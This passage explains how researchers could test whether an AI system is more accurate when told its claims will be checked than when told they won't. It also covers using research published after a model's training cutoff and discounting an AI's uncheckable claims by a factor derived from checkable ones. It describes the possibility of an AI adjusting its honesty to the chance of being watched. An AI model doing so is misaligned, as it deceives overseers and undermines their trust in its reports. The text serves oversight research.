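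To test for strategic behaviour, researchers could tell the AI in a random half of cases that they will check its claims, and in the other half that nobody will. If the AI is less accurate in the second half, it is adjusting its answers to the chance of being checked. If it is equally accurate in both, it may be honest, or it may not believe what the researchers told it.

Waiting years for results would make the test useless for most models. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research finished after a model's training data ends, so that the answers already exist but the model hasn't seen them. They also suggest tasks that experts can judge easily and non-experts can't. A non-expert would act as the overseer, and experts would supply the answers afterwards. Researchers would have to watch for leaks, since newer models quickly learn about published results, as happened in Epoch AI's test.

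Overseers could use the results to correct an AI's record on checkable claims before applying it to uncheckable ones. In the 100-claim example, the odds that a claim is true are 6 to 1 for checkable claims and 1.5 to 1 for uncheckable ones, so the overseer should divide the odds by 4. If the same factor applied to another AI whose checkable claims were true 95% of the time, or odds of 19 to 1, its uncheckable claims would have odds of 4.75 to 1, or a probability of about 83%. They would be worth acting on at the original stakes.

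Reliability on checkable claims might not carry over to claims that can never be checked, such as what would have happened without a price cut. Researchers could get some idea of this by comparing accuracy on claims that take a week, a year and five years to resolve. If accuracy falls steadily as the wait grows, an overseer should be especially wary of claims that never resolve.
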